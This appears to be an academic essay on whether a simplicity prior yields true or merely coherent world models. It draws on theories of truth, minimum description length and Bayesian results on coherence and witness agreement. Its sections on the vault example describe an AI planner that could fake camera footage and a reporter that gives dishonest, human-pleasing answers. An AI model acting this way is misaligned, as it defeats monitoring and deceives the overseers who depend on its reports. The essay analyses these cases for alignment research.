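# Does a simplicity prior favor true world models or merely coherent ones?

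## What does it mean for a simple world model to be true, or only coherent?

A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data are seen, giving less probability to those that take longer to describe. It makes precise Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, and is used in statistics, machine learning theory and the philosophy of science. People disagree about what this preference achieves. A learner that starts from short hypotheses and keeps those that fit the data may end up with a true model of the world, or with one that is coherent and fits the data but is false.

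A world model is whatever a learner uses to represent how its observations come about, including things it does not observe. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes the world models that AI researchers look for as internal representations that track entities and states and capture causes, not just statistical correlations. A model's latent variables are the quantities that nobody observes but that help explain what people do observe. A doctor who sees a rash and a fever and suspects measles has a small world model, possibly a wrong one, with the infection as its latent variable.

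Philosophers have two main accounts of what makes a claim true. On the correspondence theory, a claim is true if it matches how things are. In Bertrand Russell's version, a belief is true "when there is a corresponding fact" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*). On the coherence theory, a claim is true if it fits into a specified system of claims. Fitting has to mean more than being consistent with the system, because two claims can each be consistent with it and still contradict each other, in which case they cannot both be true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Coherence Theory of Truth*). A more plausible version requires the claims to support one another, with each helping to explain the others.

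### Description length and the simplicity prior

The simplicity of a hypothesis can be measured by its description length, which is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to state it in some fixed language, for instance as a computer program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give the example of a coffee mug in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. A mug with a word printed on it is less simple than the same mug without the word, because it takes longer to describe precisely. Similarly, a string of one thousand 9s is simple because the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it completely, while a typical random string of a thousand digits has no complete description much shorter than itself.

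Data also have a description length, relative to a hypothesis. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* sets out the standard coding scheme, in which data that a hypothesis gives probability P take −log₂ P bits to encode. An outcome that the hypothesis made certain takes zero bits, and an outcome with probability one eighth takes three. The simplest version of the method then picks the hypothesis that minimizes the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data given the hypothesis. A very elaborate hypothesis reduces the bits needed for the data but takes too many bits to describe itself.

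A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of L bits a weight of 2 to the power −L, so each extra bit halves the weight. (The weights add up to at most one provided that no program in the language is the beginning of another.) The essay *Occam’s Razor* uses an example to show why halving is a sensible rate. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin six times and gets HTTHHT. A program that stores this sequence fits the result 64 times better than a program for a fair coin, which gives any particular sequence a probability of 1/64. But storing six tosses takes six more bits, which divides the program's prior weight by 64. The two factors cancel, so memorizing the data gives the program no advantage.

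### The camera and the diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault in which a camera watches a diamond. Suppose two models predict the same video from the camera, frame for frame. In model A, the diamond is on its pedestal and the camera works. In model B, the diamond is gone and the camera replays an old image. The models have the same latent variables (where the diamond is, and whether the picture is live) but give them different values. Suppose also that A takes 100 bits to state and B takes 110, because B needs ten more to describe the replay. These figures are invented and far too small for a real vault, but the arithmetic works the same way with larger ones.

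Before anyone switches the camera on, the odds of A against B are 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹¹⁰, which is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies these odds by the probability of the video if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. Both models give the video the same probability, so this ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1,024 to 1, however many frames the camera records. Counting bits gives the same result. If random grain in the image takes five bits a frame to encode under either model, then after 1,000 frames A has a total of 5,100 bits and B has 5,110, which is still a gap of ten. Only an observation to which A and B assign different probabilities, such as a guard walking in and reaching for the stone, could change the gap.

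The preference for A usually serves the owner well, because B is true only if somebody has taken the diamond, got hold of old footage and fed it into the line, which rarely happens. Imagine 10,000 vaults, with thieves looping the footage in ten of them. A learner that settles on A everywhere is right in 9,990 vaults, about the success rate implied by odds of 1,024 to 1. It is wrong in the other ten, and just as confident, even though the owners bought the cameras to detect thefts like these.

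But the 1,024 need not match how often robberies actually happen. I got it from ten bits of description length, without using any crime statistics, and that length depends on the language the description is written in.

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, some universal computer exists on which its shortest program is a single bit long. They therefore ask for a "natural" machine that isn't built to favor particular strings, but admit that no rigorous definition of natural exists. The choice of machine usually matters less as data accumulate. As Grünwald explains, switching between two general-purpose languages changes description lengths by at most a constant, which becomes negligible with enough data. In the vault, however, a language with a short word for "replayed footage" could shrink the ten-bit difference between A and B or reverse its sign, and more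 video wouldn't correct this because no frame distinguishes A from B.

Both models are also coherent. In A, the diamond's presence and the working camera together explain the picture. In B, the theft gives the thieves a reason to hide it, and the replay both hides it and explains why the picture looks normal. On the correspondence theory, an empty pedestal makes A false whatever anyone believes. A coherence theorist has to ask which system of claims counts. "The diamond is there" fits very well with the present beliefs of guards who trust their screens, but probably not with what people would believe at the end of all inquiry.

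### Prediction, structure and report

A model of the vault can be right in its predictions, if the video comes out as forecast. It can be right in its structure, if its latent variables and the relations between them match what lies behind the video. It can also be right in its answers to questions, if they are true. An honest report is an answer that expresses what the model represents, so it can be false if the model is false.

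A model trained on orbits predicted them well without showing the expected structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on new orbits had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best summarized its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One, for example, was the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that was given the true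 masses, positions and velocities.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the format of the data. The earlier team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. With continuous coordinates and some added noise, Liu's team could change what the network represented by changing how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the forces almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The network with the longer history made better long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. The ellipse network represented the orbits correctly,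 since the simulated planets do follow ellipses, but it did not precisely represent the force that produces them. Whether it learned the true structure therefore depends on which part of the structure is being judged.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a test based on structure rather than accuracy. A program can predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table, yet few people would say it has a model of the game. Their definition has four parts: a world, an observation function that turns states of the world into data, a network's internal state, and a simplified picture of the world, such as a floor plan. The network contains a world model if a simple readout of its internal state gives the same picture as simplifying the world directly. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of "world model", because a picture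 that does not match fails the test.

When we apply the definition to the vault, the world is the room, the observation function is the camera, and the simplified picture is the single fact of whether the diamond is present. A room with the diamond and a robbed room with a replay produce identical frames. A network that receives only those frames must be in the same internal state in both cases, so any readout gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. No amount of training on the video can fix this, so the network needs some other input. In the setup of Christiano and colleagues, the system that forecasts the video, called the predictor, also receives the sequence of actions that the vault's machinery is about to carry out. If those actions tamper with the camera, the predictor can represent the tampering.

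Whether anyone hears about it is another matter. Christiano and colleagues add a second component, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state. A direct translator is a reporter that maps the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. During a robbery with replayed footage, the possibilities include these:

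| Predictor's model | Reporter | Video forecast | Structure | Answer to "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Direct translator | Correct | Wrong | "Yes": honest and false |
| B | Direct translator | Correct | Correct | "No": honest and true |
| B | Human simulator | Correct | Correct | "Yes": dishonest and false |

Whether simplicity favors truth needs a separate answer for each column. For prediction, a learner that averages over hypotheses by their prior weight can come to predict well without ever identifying the true one, as Rathmanner and Hutter explain. An average of A and B forecasts the vault's video correctly throughout the robbery. For structure, the answer depends on whether the true hypothesis happens to be shorter than rivals that make the same predictions. Grünwald defends the preference for short descriptions as a strategy for learning from limited data, not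 as a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. For honest report, the answer depends on the length of the procedure that turns the predictor's internal state into answers. A short and true world model could still come with a human simulator, if that were the shorter reporter.

The difference matters most when people rely on an AI system for things they cannot check themselves. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that searches through plans too complicated for its owners to follow and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best. A plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that fakes the footage can look equally good. Extra cameras help, but a capable enough planner might get around those too, so they would rather ask the system directly whether the picture is real. Training it to answer requires examples where people already know the answer. If people label those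 examples without mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator give identical replies on them.

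## Is coherence what truth consists in, or only a sign of it?

The guards who trust a looped video have beliefs that support one another and fit everything on the screens. If truth consists in coherence, it is not obvious that they are wrong about anything. On the correspondence theory, they are wrong about the diamond, although coherence might still usually be a good sign of truth.

### What the coherence theorists held

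The philosophers most often credited with the coherence theory are two British idealists, F. H. Bradley and Harold Joachim, and their American follower Brand Blanshard. Idealists deny that there is a sharp line between thought and the reality it is about. Joachim, writing in 1906, held that truth is the coherence of a whole in which every part helps to determine what the other parts are. One of his examples was the centaur, which is easy to picture as a horse with a man's head and shoulders. But it is hard to say how its internal organs would work, and giving it a place in the animal kingdom would throw anatomy and physiology into confusion. Many people once found it inconceivable that anyone lived on the far side of the earth, but the existence of such people fits with the rest of what we know, because astronomy can't be made coherent without them.

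Bradley took coherence to be mutual explanatory support, while on another account a claim coheres with a system if the system's claims entail it, strictly or loosely (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

For Bradley, a claim taken by itself is at best partly true. He discussed the claim that striking flint can produce sparks. Whether it can depends on conditions that the claim leaves out, so the opposite claim has some truth too. Adding more of these conditions to the claim makes it truer, but never makes it completely true.

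Otto Neurath reached a similar position without idealism. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists between the wars who wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics. Neurath argued that scientists test a statement by comparing it with other statements, including reports of observations, and never with bare reality. If a new report conflicts with the accepted statements, scientists can reject the report or revise the accepted statements. He compared them to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea because they can never put into dock.

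A coherence theorist also has to say which beliefs a claim must cohere with, and the answers vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James Young's version, which uses the largest consistent set of beliefs people currently hold. Hilary Putnam looked to what people like us would believe at some limit of inquiry. Some idealists seem to have had in mind the beliefs of an omniscient being.

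In the vault example, a coherence theory's verdict depends on which beliefs a true claim must cohere with. If they are present beliefs, the truth about the diamond depends on whether the largest consistent set includes the guards' beliefs or the thieves', and it might change if the thieves died. If they are the beliefs people would hold at the limit of inquiry, "the diamond is there" is false only if some evidence of the theft survives. If they are the beliefs of an omniscient being, the claim is false, because such a being would know that the pedestal is empty. This last version always agrees with the correspondence theory, but only because "omniscient" means knowing every truth, which makes the definition of truth circular.

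Putnam rejected the label "coherence theory of truth". Brons (2016) explains in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification* that Putnam identified coherence with what it is rational to accept, and called truth an idealization of that. He distinguished the two because a statement can lose its justification but not its truth. The guards' belief about the diamond is justified this morning, and will stop being justified when somebody finds the door unlocked, even though nothing about the diamond changes at that moment.

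### The hanged bishop and the uncounted sentences

In 1907 Bertrand Russell attacked the coherence theory using the example of William Stubbs, a Bishop of Oxford who, as The Philosophers' Magazine recounts, died in his bed in 1901. A good novelist could write a life of Stubbs in which he is hanged for murder and every episode explains the others. The claim that he was hanged would then cohere with one system of claims, and the claim that he died in bed with another. If coherence with some system were enough for truth, both claims would be true, which is impossible. The coherence theorist therefore has to prefer one system, but can't prefer it for matching the facts without conceding that truth is correspondence.

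Some coherence theorists have tried to choose the system by its size, its simplicity or its fit with experience. The usual objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that two systems might do equally well on all of these. The vault case raises a different problem, because model A, in which the diamond is present, fits the video exactly as well as model B and is ten bits shorter. A theorist who chose the system by simplicity and fit would have to call A true even during the robbery. A simplicity prior would then be right by definition in such cases.

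Coherence theorists have a better reply. They say that truth is coherence with a system of beliefs, not with any system somebody could make up, and nobody believes the story about the gallows. Ralph Walker objected that this reply tacitly relies on facts. If the special status of a system S depends on people believing it, then "S is believed" must itself be true. It is true either because of a plain fact, as on the correspondence theory, or because people believe that they believe S, and so on without end. Young answers that people's believing S can be an objective fact even though the claim "S is believed", like every other claim, is true because it coheres with S. The regress is harmless on this view, and the correspondence theory has a similar one, since "this claim corresponds to the facts" must itself correspond to the facts.

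I think the reply succeeds against invented systems. It does not help with a false system that everybody believes, which is what worries the owner of the vault. Anyone who finds it absurd that universal deception could make a claim true has to define truth as coherence with what would be believed at the limit of inquiry, or give up the coherence theory.

Russell also argued that when people reject the gallows story because it clashes with what they know about Stubbs, they rely on those other claims being true in the everyday sense. The coherence theory uses this everyday sense to build its system but can't explain it. In *Russell's Worst Invention?*, Stewart Candlish and Nic Damnjanovic blame Russell for much of the confusion about coherence, but even they call this observation acute.

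The other standard objection concerns truths that no system of beliefs contains. Either Jane Austen wrote exactly ten sentences on November 17, 1807, or she wrote some other number, possibly none. Nobody now has beliefs that would settle the number, and probably nobody ever will. So some claim about the number is true although it coheres with no one's beliefs, and truth must be something other than coherence. The coherence theorist's standard reply is that this begs the question, since it assumes that a claim can be true without cohering with any set of beliefs. That is fair as far as it goes. But it commits the coherence theorist to saying that "she wrote exactly ten" may be neither true nor false, and most people would want a strong argument before they accepted that about a woman with a pen and a sheet of paper. (A theorist who appeals to an omniscient being escapes the objection, because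 such a being knows the number.)

Colin McGinn raised a related objection. Suppose "snow falls from the sky" is true exactly when the belief that snow falls coheres with other beliefs. Everyone also grants that the sentence is true exactly when snow falls. It seems to follow that snow falls only when certain beliefs cohere, so a world without minds could have no snow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coherence theorists reply that McGinn wrongly assumes that falling snow makes the sentence true. The reply is consistent, but they must then explain why the truth of a sentence about snow has so little to do with snow. Idealists have an answer, because they think reality is itself something like a system of beliefs. Dimech, in *A New Approach to the Coherence Theory of Truth*, concludes that anyone who offers coherence as the meaning of truth must accept some form of idealism.

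### A badly drawn opposition

Bradley and Joachim might not have recognized the theory that these objections attack. According to Candlish and Damnjanovic, Joachim never used the phrase "coherence theory of truth". Russell introduced it when he reviewed Joachim's ideas, and with the example of Stubbs he also introduced the doctrine that each separate claim is true because it belongs to some coherent set of claims. Bradley instead thought that at most one judgment could be true, the one that took in the whole of reality. Even that judgment would fall short, because describing reality means cutting it into pieces. To be completely true, it would have to become reality rather than describe it. This is an identity theory of truth, on which a true thought is the same thing as the reality it concerns. It involves coherence only because Bradley thought reality was coherent.

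Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that the textbook theory also turns into an identity theory once its holders take it seriously. Many people who talk of coherence seem to picture a world outside our beliefs that we can't reach. But if that world plays no part in making any claim true, the favored set of judgments is all the reality there is. A judgment is then true by being part of reality, and coherence no longer explains its truth. *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* extends the historical charge to all the philosophers usually called coherence theorists, and suggests that the position may never have been more than a set of slogans.

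The historical case is convincing for Bradley, whose remarks about flint make little sense as a theory of separate true claims. But the position does have a defender in Young, who has argued for it at length. Reclassifying the views also doesn't remove the disagreement over the vault, because people can still ask whether anything outside the guards' beliefs makes those beliefs true or false.

### Checking a belief against the facts

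The correspondence theory has a difficulty of its own, which the Encyclopedia.com article *Coherence Theory of Truth* illustrates with the judgment that there is a cat on the mat. To test the judgment you look, but looking gives you another judgment, about what you see. You have compared the first judgment with a second one rather than with a bare fact. Neurath and his fellow positivist Carl Hempel concluded that we can know whether a claim coheres with our beliefs but never whether it corresponds to reality.

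Even if they were right, it would not follow that truth is coherence. A claim can match the facts even if nobody can check that it does, just as Austen can have written ten sentences even if nobody can count them. The coherence theorist has to show that claims cannot correspond to facts at all. Young tries to show this with an argument about meaning. He argues that a sentence is made true by the conditions in which speakers regularly assert it. Speakers can only go by conditions they can recognize, and those are the conditions in which the sentence coheres with what they already believe. A correspondence theorist can accept this limit on what speakers can recognize but deny that the conditions in which they assert a sentence are what make it true. The guards say "the diamond is there" when the screen shows a diamond, but they are talking about the diamond, which is why they would take the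 sentence back if they found the pedestal empty.

Blanshard argued more directly that truth is not correspondence with objective facts. Coherence is our test of truth, he said, and it could not be if truth were correspondence, because nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches the facts. Nicholas Rescher pointed out that this argument works only if coherence is an infallible test. A thermometer is a test of fever even though it sometimes gives a wrong reading, and nobody infers that fever consists in the position of the mercury. If coherence is a good but fallible test, coherent beliefs should occasionally be false, so allowing for this is no objection to a theory of truth.

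Dimech distinguishes between describing which things are true and saying what being true amounts to. Every possible figure with three sides also has three angles, yet having three sides is a different property from having three angles. Similarly, all true claims might cohere with one another, as they would if the world itself is coherent, and truth could still be correspondence. The reverse inference, from coherence to truth, is the one that matters for a simplicity prior. Many philosophers who reject the coherence theory of truth have defended that inference in some form.

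### Arguments from coherence to correspondence

Any defense of it has to meet what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is hard to see how it could carry any information about what lies outside them. C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses whose testimonies agree: none of them would be enough alone, but together they can support a verdict. (Later writers turned this comparison into theorems about probability.)

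Donald Davidson's answer began with how people understand each other. A linguist studying a language that nobody has translated might hear the same word whenever a rabbit runs past, and guess that it means "rabbit". Her guess assumes that the speakers' beliefs are mostly true, and in particular that they think a rabbit is there when one is. If she supposed that they were wrong about nearly everything, she would have no reason to give their words one meaning over another. So to understand people at all, an interpreter has to treat most of their beliefs as true.

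This shows that the linguist and the speakers agree, but they could both be wrong. Davidson tried to rule this out by imagining an omniscient interpreter, who could not be mistaken and who would use the same method and also find the speakers mostly right. He later dismissed the idea as a "sortie into science fiction", as Brons reports, and relied on an argument about what causes beliefs. In the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. A child learns "dog" by responding to the same dogs as a parent, and communication would be impossible without such shared causes. Our most basic beliefs must therefore be mostly true, and if most of our beliefs are true, fitting in with them is a reason to accept a new belief.

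Davidson came to regret calling this a coherence theory. He thought truth was too basic a concept to define. Glanzberg (2018) notes in *The Concept of Truth* that Davidson had also once endorsed a version of the correspondence theory and later rejected it emphatically. Brons classes the result as a hybrid of coherentism and foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have support that doesn't come from other beliefs. That seems right to me, because the basic beliefs get their reliability from the things that cause them, such as dogs and rabbits, and coherence passes that reliability on to other beliefs.

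Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that beliefs are mostly true. Suppose a guard has a thousand beliefs about the vault and 990 of them are correct, including what diamonds are, where the door is and how cameras work. The ten false ones could still include the only one the owner cares about. Davidson agreed that any single belief may be false, and a robbery requires only a few false beliefs that support each other. Basic beliefs may also not be about their usual causes, as Davidson's argument requires them to be. This doubt is close to Putnam's earlier question of whether anything fixes what a theory refers to.

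In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour required a system of beliefs to treat as reliable many of the beliefs that simply come to us, without our inferring or choosing them, such as the belief that there is something red on the table. These beliefs keep arriving from outside the system's control and can conflict with it. A made-up system, such as the novelist's life of Stubbs, would soon become incoherent if it had to accommodate every letter and parish register that turned up. BonJour argued that if a system keeps taking in such observational beliefs and stays coherent and stable over the long run, the best explanation is that it corresponds, at least roughly, to an independent reality.

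The obvious rival explanation is a deceiver, such as an evil demon who feeds us consistent experiences. BonJour replies that a demon about whom we know nothing else might produce any experiences, most of them chaotic, so this hypothesis doesn't lead us to expect coherence. He adds that if we specify that the demon wants to give us coherent experiences, we have picked one particular demon out of many, and it starts with a low probability.

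BonJour's argument here works much as the simplicity prior does in the vault, where model B's extra details count against it. Long-run coherence under observation may well rule out careless inventions, but it can't distinguish A from B, since the loop keeps supplying observations that fit both. The preference for A has to come from a judgment that elaborate deceptions are improbable before any evidence comes in. That judgment is reasonable, but it means the argument already relies on something very like a simplicity prior, so using it to justify one would be circular. BonJour later gave up coherentism for a form of foundationalism.

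Paul Thagard argues from the history of science that coherence of the right kind leads to truth. He rejects the coherence theory of truth itself, saying that it gives minds "too large a place in constituting truth" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For him, the right kind of coherence is explanatory, and the theory must become broader by explaining more facts and deeper as scientists find the mechanisms underlying those it describes. Germ theory became broader as it was extended from a few diseases to many, and deeper as biologists worked out how bacteria damage tissue and then the chemistry of their toxins. If germs did not exist, it would be very surprising for scientists to keep finding out more about how they work.

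Breadth without depth is a weaker sign of truth. In the nineteenth century physicists explained more and more about light by treating it as a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, but they never found a satisfactory account of how the ether itself worked, and they eventually dropped the idea. This fits Thagard's view, since the lack of depth was a warning. But the test is hard to use at the time, because a theory that nobody has deepened yet may be false, or it may be true but impossible to deepen without better instruments.

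Another limit is that broadening and deepening count in favor of general theories, such as a theory of optics or of how cameras work, and "The diamond is there this morning" is not a general theory. The guards could correctly understand their camera down to the physics of its sensor and still be looking at old footage.

### Where this leaves a simple world model

A person can hold different theories of truth for different subjects. Crispin Wright finds the coherence theory attractive for claims about mathematics, morals, and what would have happened if things had gone differently, where it is hard to point to an objective fact that makes the claim true. W. V. Quine thought that scientific claims can be tested against nature, but moral claims only against our other moral standards. A learner with a simplicity prior might form views on any of these subjects, but the question is sharpest for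 a plain matter of fact, like where the diamond is.

On a strict coherence theory, the question of whether such a learner ends up with a true model or a merely coherent one has almost no content. "Merely coherent" can only mean that the model coheres with the wrong set of beliefs. The learner's beliefs may cohere with each other but still be false because they conflict with everybody else's, or with what people would believe after a complete inquiry. But if its model agreed with the set the theory specifies, the model could not be false.

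On a correspondence theory, the question is how reliably coherence indicates truth, and the answer can depend on the circumstances. A false model that arises by accident will usually contain an inconsistency, just as people who misremember an event seldom make the same mistakes. But a thief who forges evidence tries to make it coherent, so the vault's owner learns very little from the coherence of the evidence.

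## Are more coherent beliefs more likely to be true?

C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to agreeing witnesses, and his comparison can be stated exactly in probability theory. In a 1946 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argued that false witnesses who speak separately would hardly ever tell the same story, because each could have told any of a very large number of false ones. If witnesses do agree, he concluded, their story is very probably true, even if it was improbable to begin with. He applied the same reasoning to memories and sense perceptions.

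### Three witnesses

*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (Roche 2010) describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, so the probability that one of them, Smith, did it starts at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose detectives ask three witnesses whether it was Smith, and each says yes with probability 0.75 if it was and 0.25 if it wasn't. A yes is three times as likely if Smith is guilty, so each yes multiplies the odds by three. After one yes the odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25. After two the odds are even, and after three they are 27 to 9, a probability of 0.75.

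Now suppose that the other two witnesses simply repeat whatever the first one says. They would then say yes whether or not Smith is guilty, so their answers leave the probability at 0.25, even though the detectives have the same three statements. If the second witness copies the first witness half the time and answers independently otherwise, the second yes multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The first two yeses together then bring the probability to 0.32, instead of the 0.5 they would give if they were independent.

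Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, explains that the witnesses must be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether Smith did it, one witness's answer tells us nothing more about what another will say. Their answers are still related when we don't know whether he did it. The chance that the second witness will say yes rises from 0.3 before anyone has spoken to 0.375 after the first witness says yes, because the first yes makes it more likely that Smith is guilty.

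The witnesses must also be somewhat reliable individually. If they are equally likely to say Smith is guilty whether or not he is, each answer multiplies the odds of his guilt by one, so no number of answers changes those odds. Lewis accepted this, but BonJour thought that independent agreement could make reports credible even if none had any credibility by itself. Olsson proved that it can't, given conditional independence, even when the witnesses make different claims that fit together. He generalized an earlier proof by Michael Huemer, who later changed his mind about what it showed.

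Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, suggests that coherentists need only a weaker kind of independence. They can assume just that, once one witness has said yes, the other is more likely to say yes if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two people each say yes half the time, whether or not Smith is guilty, but their answers always match if he is guilty and never match if he is innocent. One yes is worthless as evidence, but two yeses prove his guilt. Two noes also prove it, which Huemer agrees no coherentist would want. He therefore redefines a worthless witness as one whose yes leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness doesn't confirm it.

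This definition is too broad. The witnesses against Smith satisfy it, since a yes from one triples the odds and a no from the other divides them by three, yet a yes from either witness alone raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.25. In fact, any witnesses who satisfy Huemer's definition and whose agreement raises the probability must have some individual credibility, as Lewis required. If a yes and a no together leave the probability unchanged, and two yeses raise it, then one yes raises it before anyone has heard the other witness, because the probability at that point is a weighted average of those two cases.

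### Adding a belief

A measure of coherence is truth-conducive if a set of claims that scores higher on it is always more likely to be true as a whole. Philosophers have proposed many formulas for coherence, and whether coherence is truth-conducive depends on which is used. The overlap measure, which Olsson and David Glass described independently, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which is the probability that all would be true if the claims were statistically independent.

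The two measures can differ on whether one set of claims is more coherent than another. If two witnesses both name Smith, the overlap is 1 and Shogenji's measure is 0.1/0.01, or 10. If both say "Smith, Jones or Brown", the overlap is still 1, but Shogenji's measure falls to 0.3/0.09, or about 3.3. Olsson takes overlap to measure how fully the claims agree, and Shogenji's formula to measure how striking their agreement is.

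In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent doesn't thereby make it more likely to be true. Their example, which Merricks (1995) quotes in full in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, is about a detective who has good evidence that Dunnit committed a murder. But a credible witness reports seeing Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time, so the detective's beliefs don't fit together well. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. Adding the belief about the twin makes the set more coherent but less likely to be wholly true, because every extra belief that the others don't imply is another chance to be wrong.

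Merricks replies that people want true beliefs, not a set with no errors. Anyone who wanted only to avoid errors could do so by believing almost nothing. The belief that Dunnit did it is more probable once the twin explains the alibi, and none of the detective's other original beliefs is less probable than before. This is a good reply, although it changes the question from how probable the whole set is to how probable each belief in it is.

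Another reply is still about the whole set of claims, but it takes into account that someone has reported each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simpler example, in which Jane says that Tweety is a bird, Carl says that Tweety can't fly, and Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. Rick's claim makes the other two fit together. Before anyone has spoken, "bird, flightless and penguin" can't be more probable than "bird and flightless". But the relevant comparison is between the shorter set given two reports and the longer set given three, and Luc Bovens and Olsson showed that the longer set can be more probable.

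Calculating this takes a formula, which also underlies the main result against coherence. Suppose that n independent sources make one claim each. Each source makes its claim with probability p if it is true and q if it is false, and x = q/p, so a smaller x means better sources. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false. A case with i false claims gives the full set of reports a probability of pⁿ⁻ⁱqⁱ, which is xⁱ times what it would be if every claim were true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that all the claims are true, given the reports, is

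a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals: 20 penguins, 5 other flightless birds, 475 flying birds, 490 flightless animals that aren't birds, and 10 bats. Let x = 0.1. With only Jane's and Carl's reports, 25 animals fit both claims, 965 fit exactly one and 10 fit neither, so the probability that both claims are true is 25/(25 + 96.5 + 0.1), or about 0.21. When Rick's report is added, the probability that all three claims are true is 20/(20 + 0.5 + 9.65 + 0.01), or about 0.66. Shogenji's measure also rises, from about 0.1 to 3.9. The larger set is therefore more coherent and, given the evidence for it, more probable.

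Klein and Warfield's argument therefore fails, but so far this is only one favorable example. A general claim that coherence makes truth more likely has to hold other things equal, since a less coherent set can be more probable if it comes from better witnesses. Philosophers disagree about what to hold equal. Shogenji proposed comparing only sets whose separate probabilities have the same product. Among such sets, a higher score on his own coherence measure always means a higher joint probability, because the measure is the joint probability divided by that product. Olsson objects that the product is too closely tied to coherence to be a separate factor, and holds fixed only the reliability and independence of the sources.

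### Two impossibility results

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, hold more fixed than Olsson does and still get a negative answer. They compare sets of claims that have the same prior probability of being wholly true and are reported by independent, equally reliable sources. They assume that coherence depends only on the prior probabilities of the claims and their combinations, and that any two sets can be ranked by it. They prove that, for sets of three or more claims, no such ranking guarantees that the more coherent set is at least as probable after the reports.

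A slight variation on their example shows why. S and T are each a set of three claims. For each set, the table gives the prior probability of each possible number of false claims, then the probability that all three claims are true given the reports.

| Set | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, if x = 0.1 | All true, if x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.620 | 0.063 |
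| T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.649 | 0.060 |

T is more probable than S when the sources are good and less probable when they are poor, with the order changing at x = 1/6. Good sources rarely make two mistakes together, so the main alternative to "all true" is "exactly one false", and S has more prior probability on that outcome than T does. Poor sources make two mistakes almost as readily as one, which counts against T because 0.70 of its prior probability is on exactly two errors.

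Any formula that depends only on the prior probabilities gives S the same coherence score in both columns, and likewise T, because the quality of the sources doesn't affect it. If it scores S higher, it is wrong when x = 0.1, and if it scores T higher, it is wrong when x = 0.9. A formula could also score them equally. Olsson (2005) points out in *The Impossibility of Coherence* that a tie doesn't contradict the rule that more coherence means more probability. But it doesn't help us choose between S and T, and one of them is always more probable except at the crossover.

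The difficulty doesn't arise when comparing two pairs of claims with the same prior probability that both claims are true. The pair with the lower prior probability of containing exactly one false claim is always more probable after the reports, however reliable the sources are.

Olsson's own theorem needs just two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Each is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a guesser, who makes the claim with a probability equal to its prior, h. Nobody knows which kind they are. If both make the claim, its probability becomes

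(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

A low prior makes the claim less probable at the start, but it also makes two guessers less likely to hit on it by chance. For a fixed r, the final probability falls as the prior h increases from zero, reaches its lowest point at h = r/(1 + r), and then rises.

Suppose two witnesses both say "Smith did it", a claim with a prior probability of 0.1. In another investigation, two witnesses both say "Smith, Jones or Brown did it", which has a prior of 0.3. If r, the probability that a witness is reliable, is 0.5, the specific claim is now more probable than the vague one, at 0.93 against 0.89. If r is 0.1, the vague claim is more probable, at 0.45 against 0.33.

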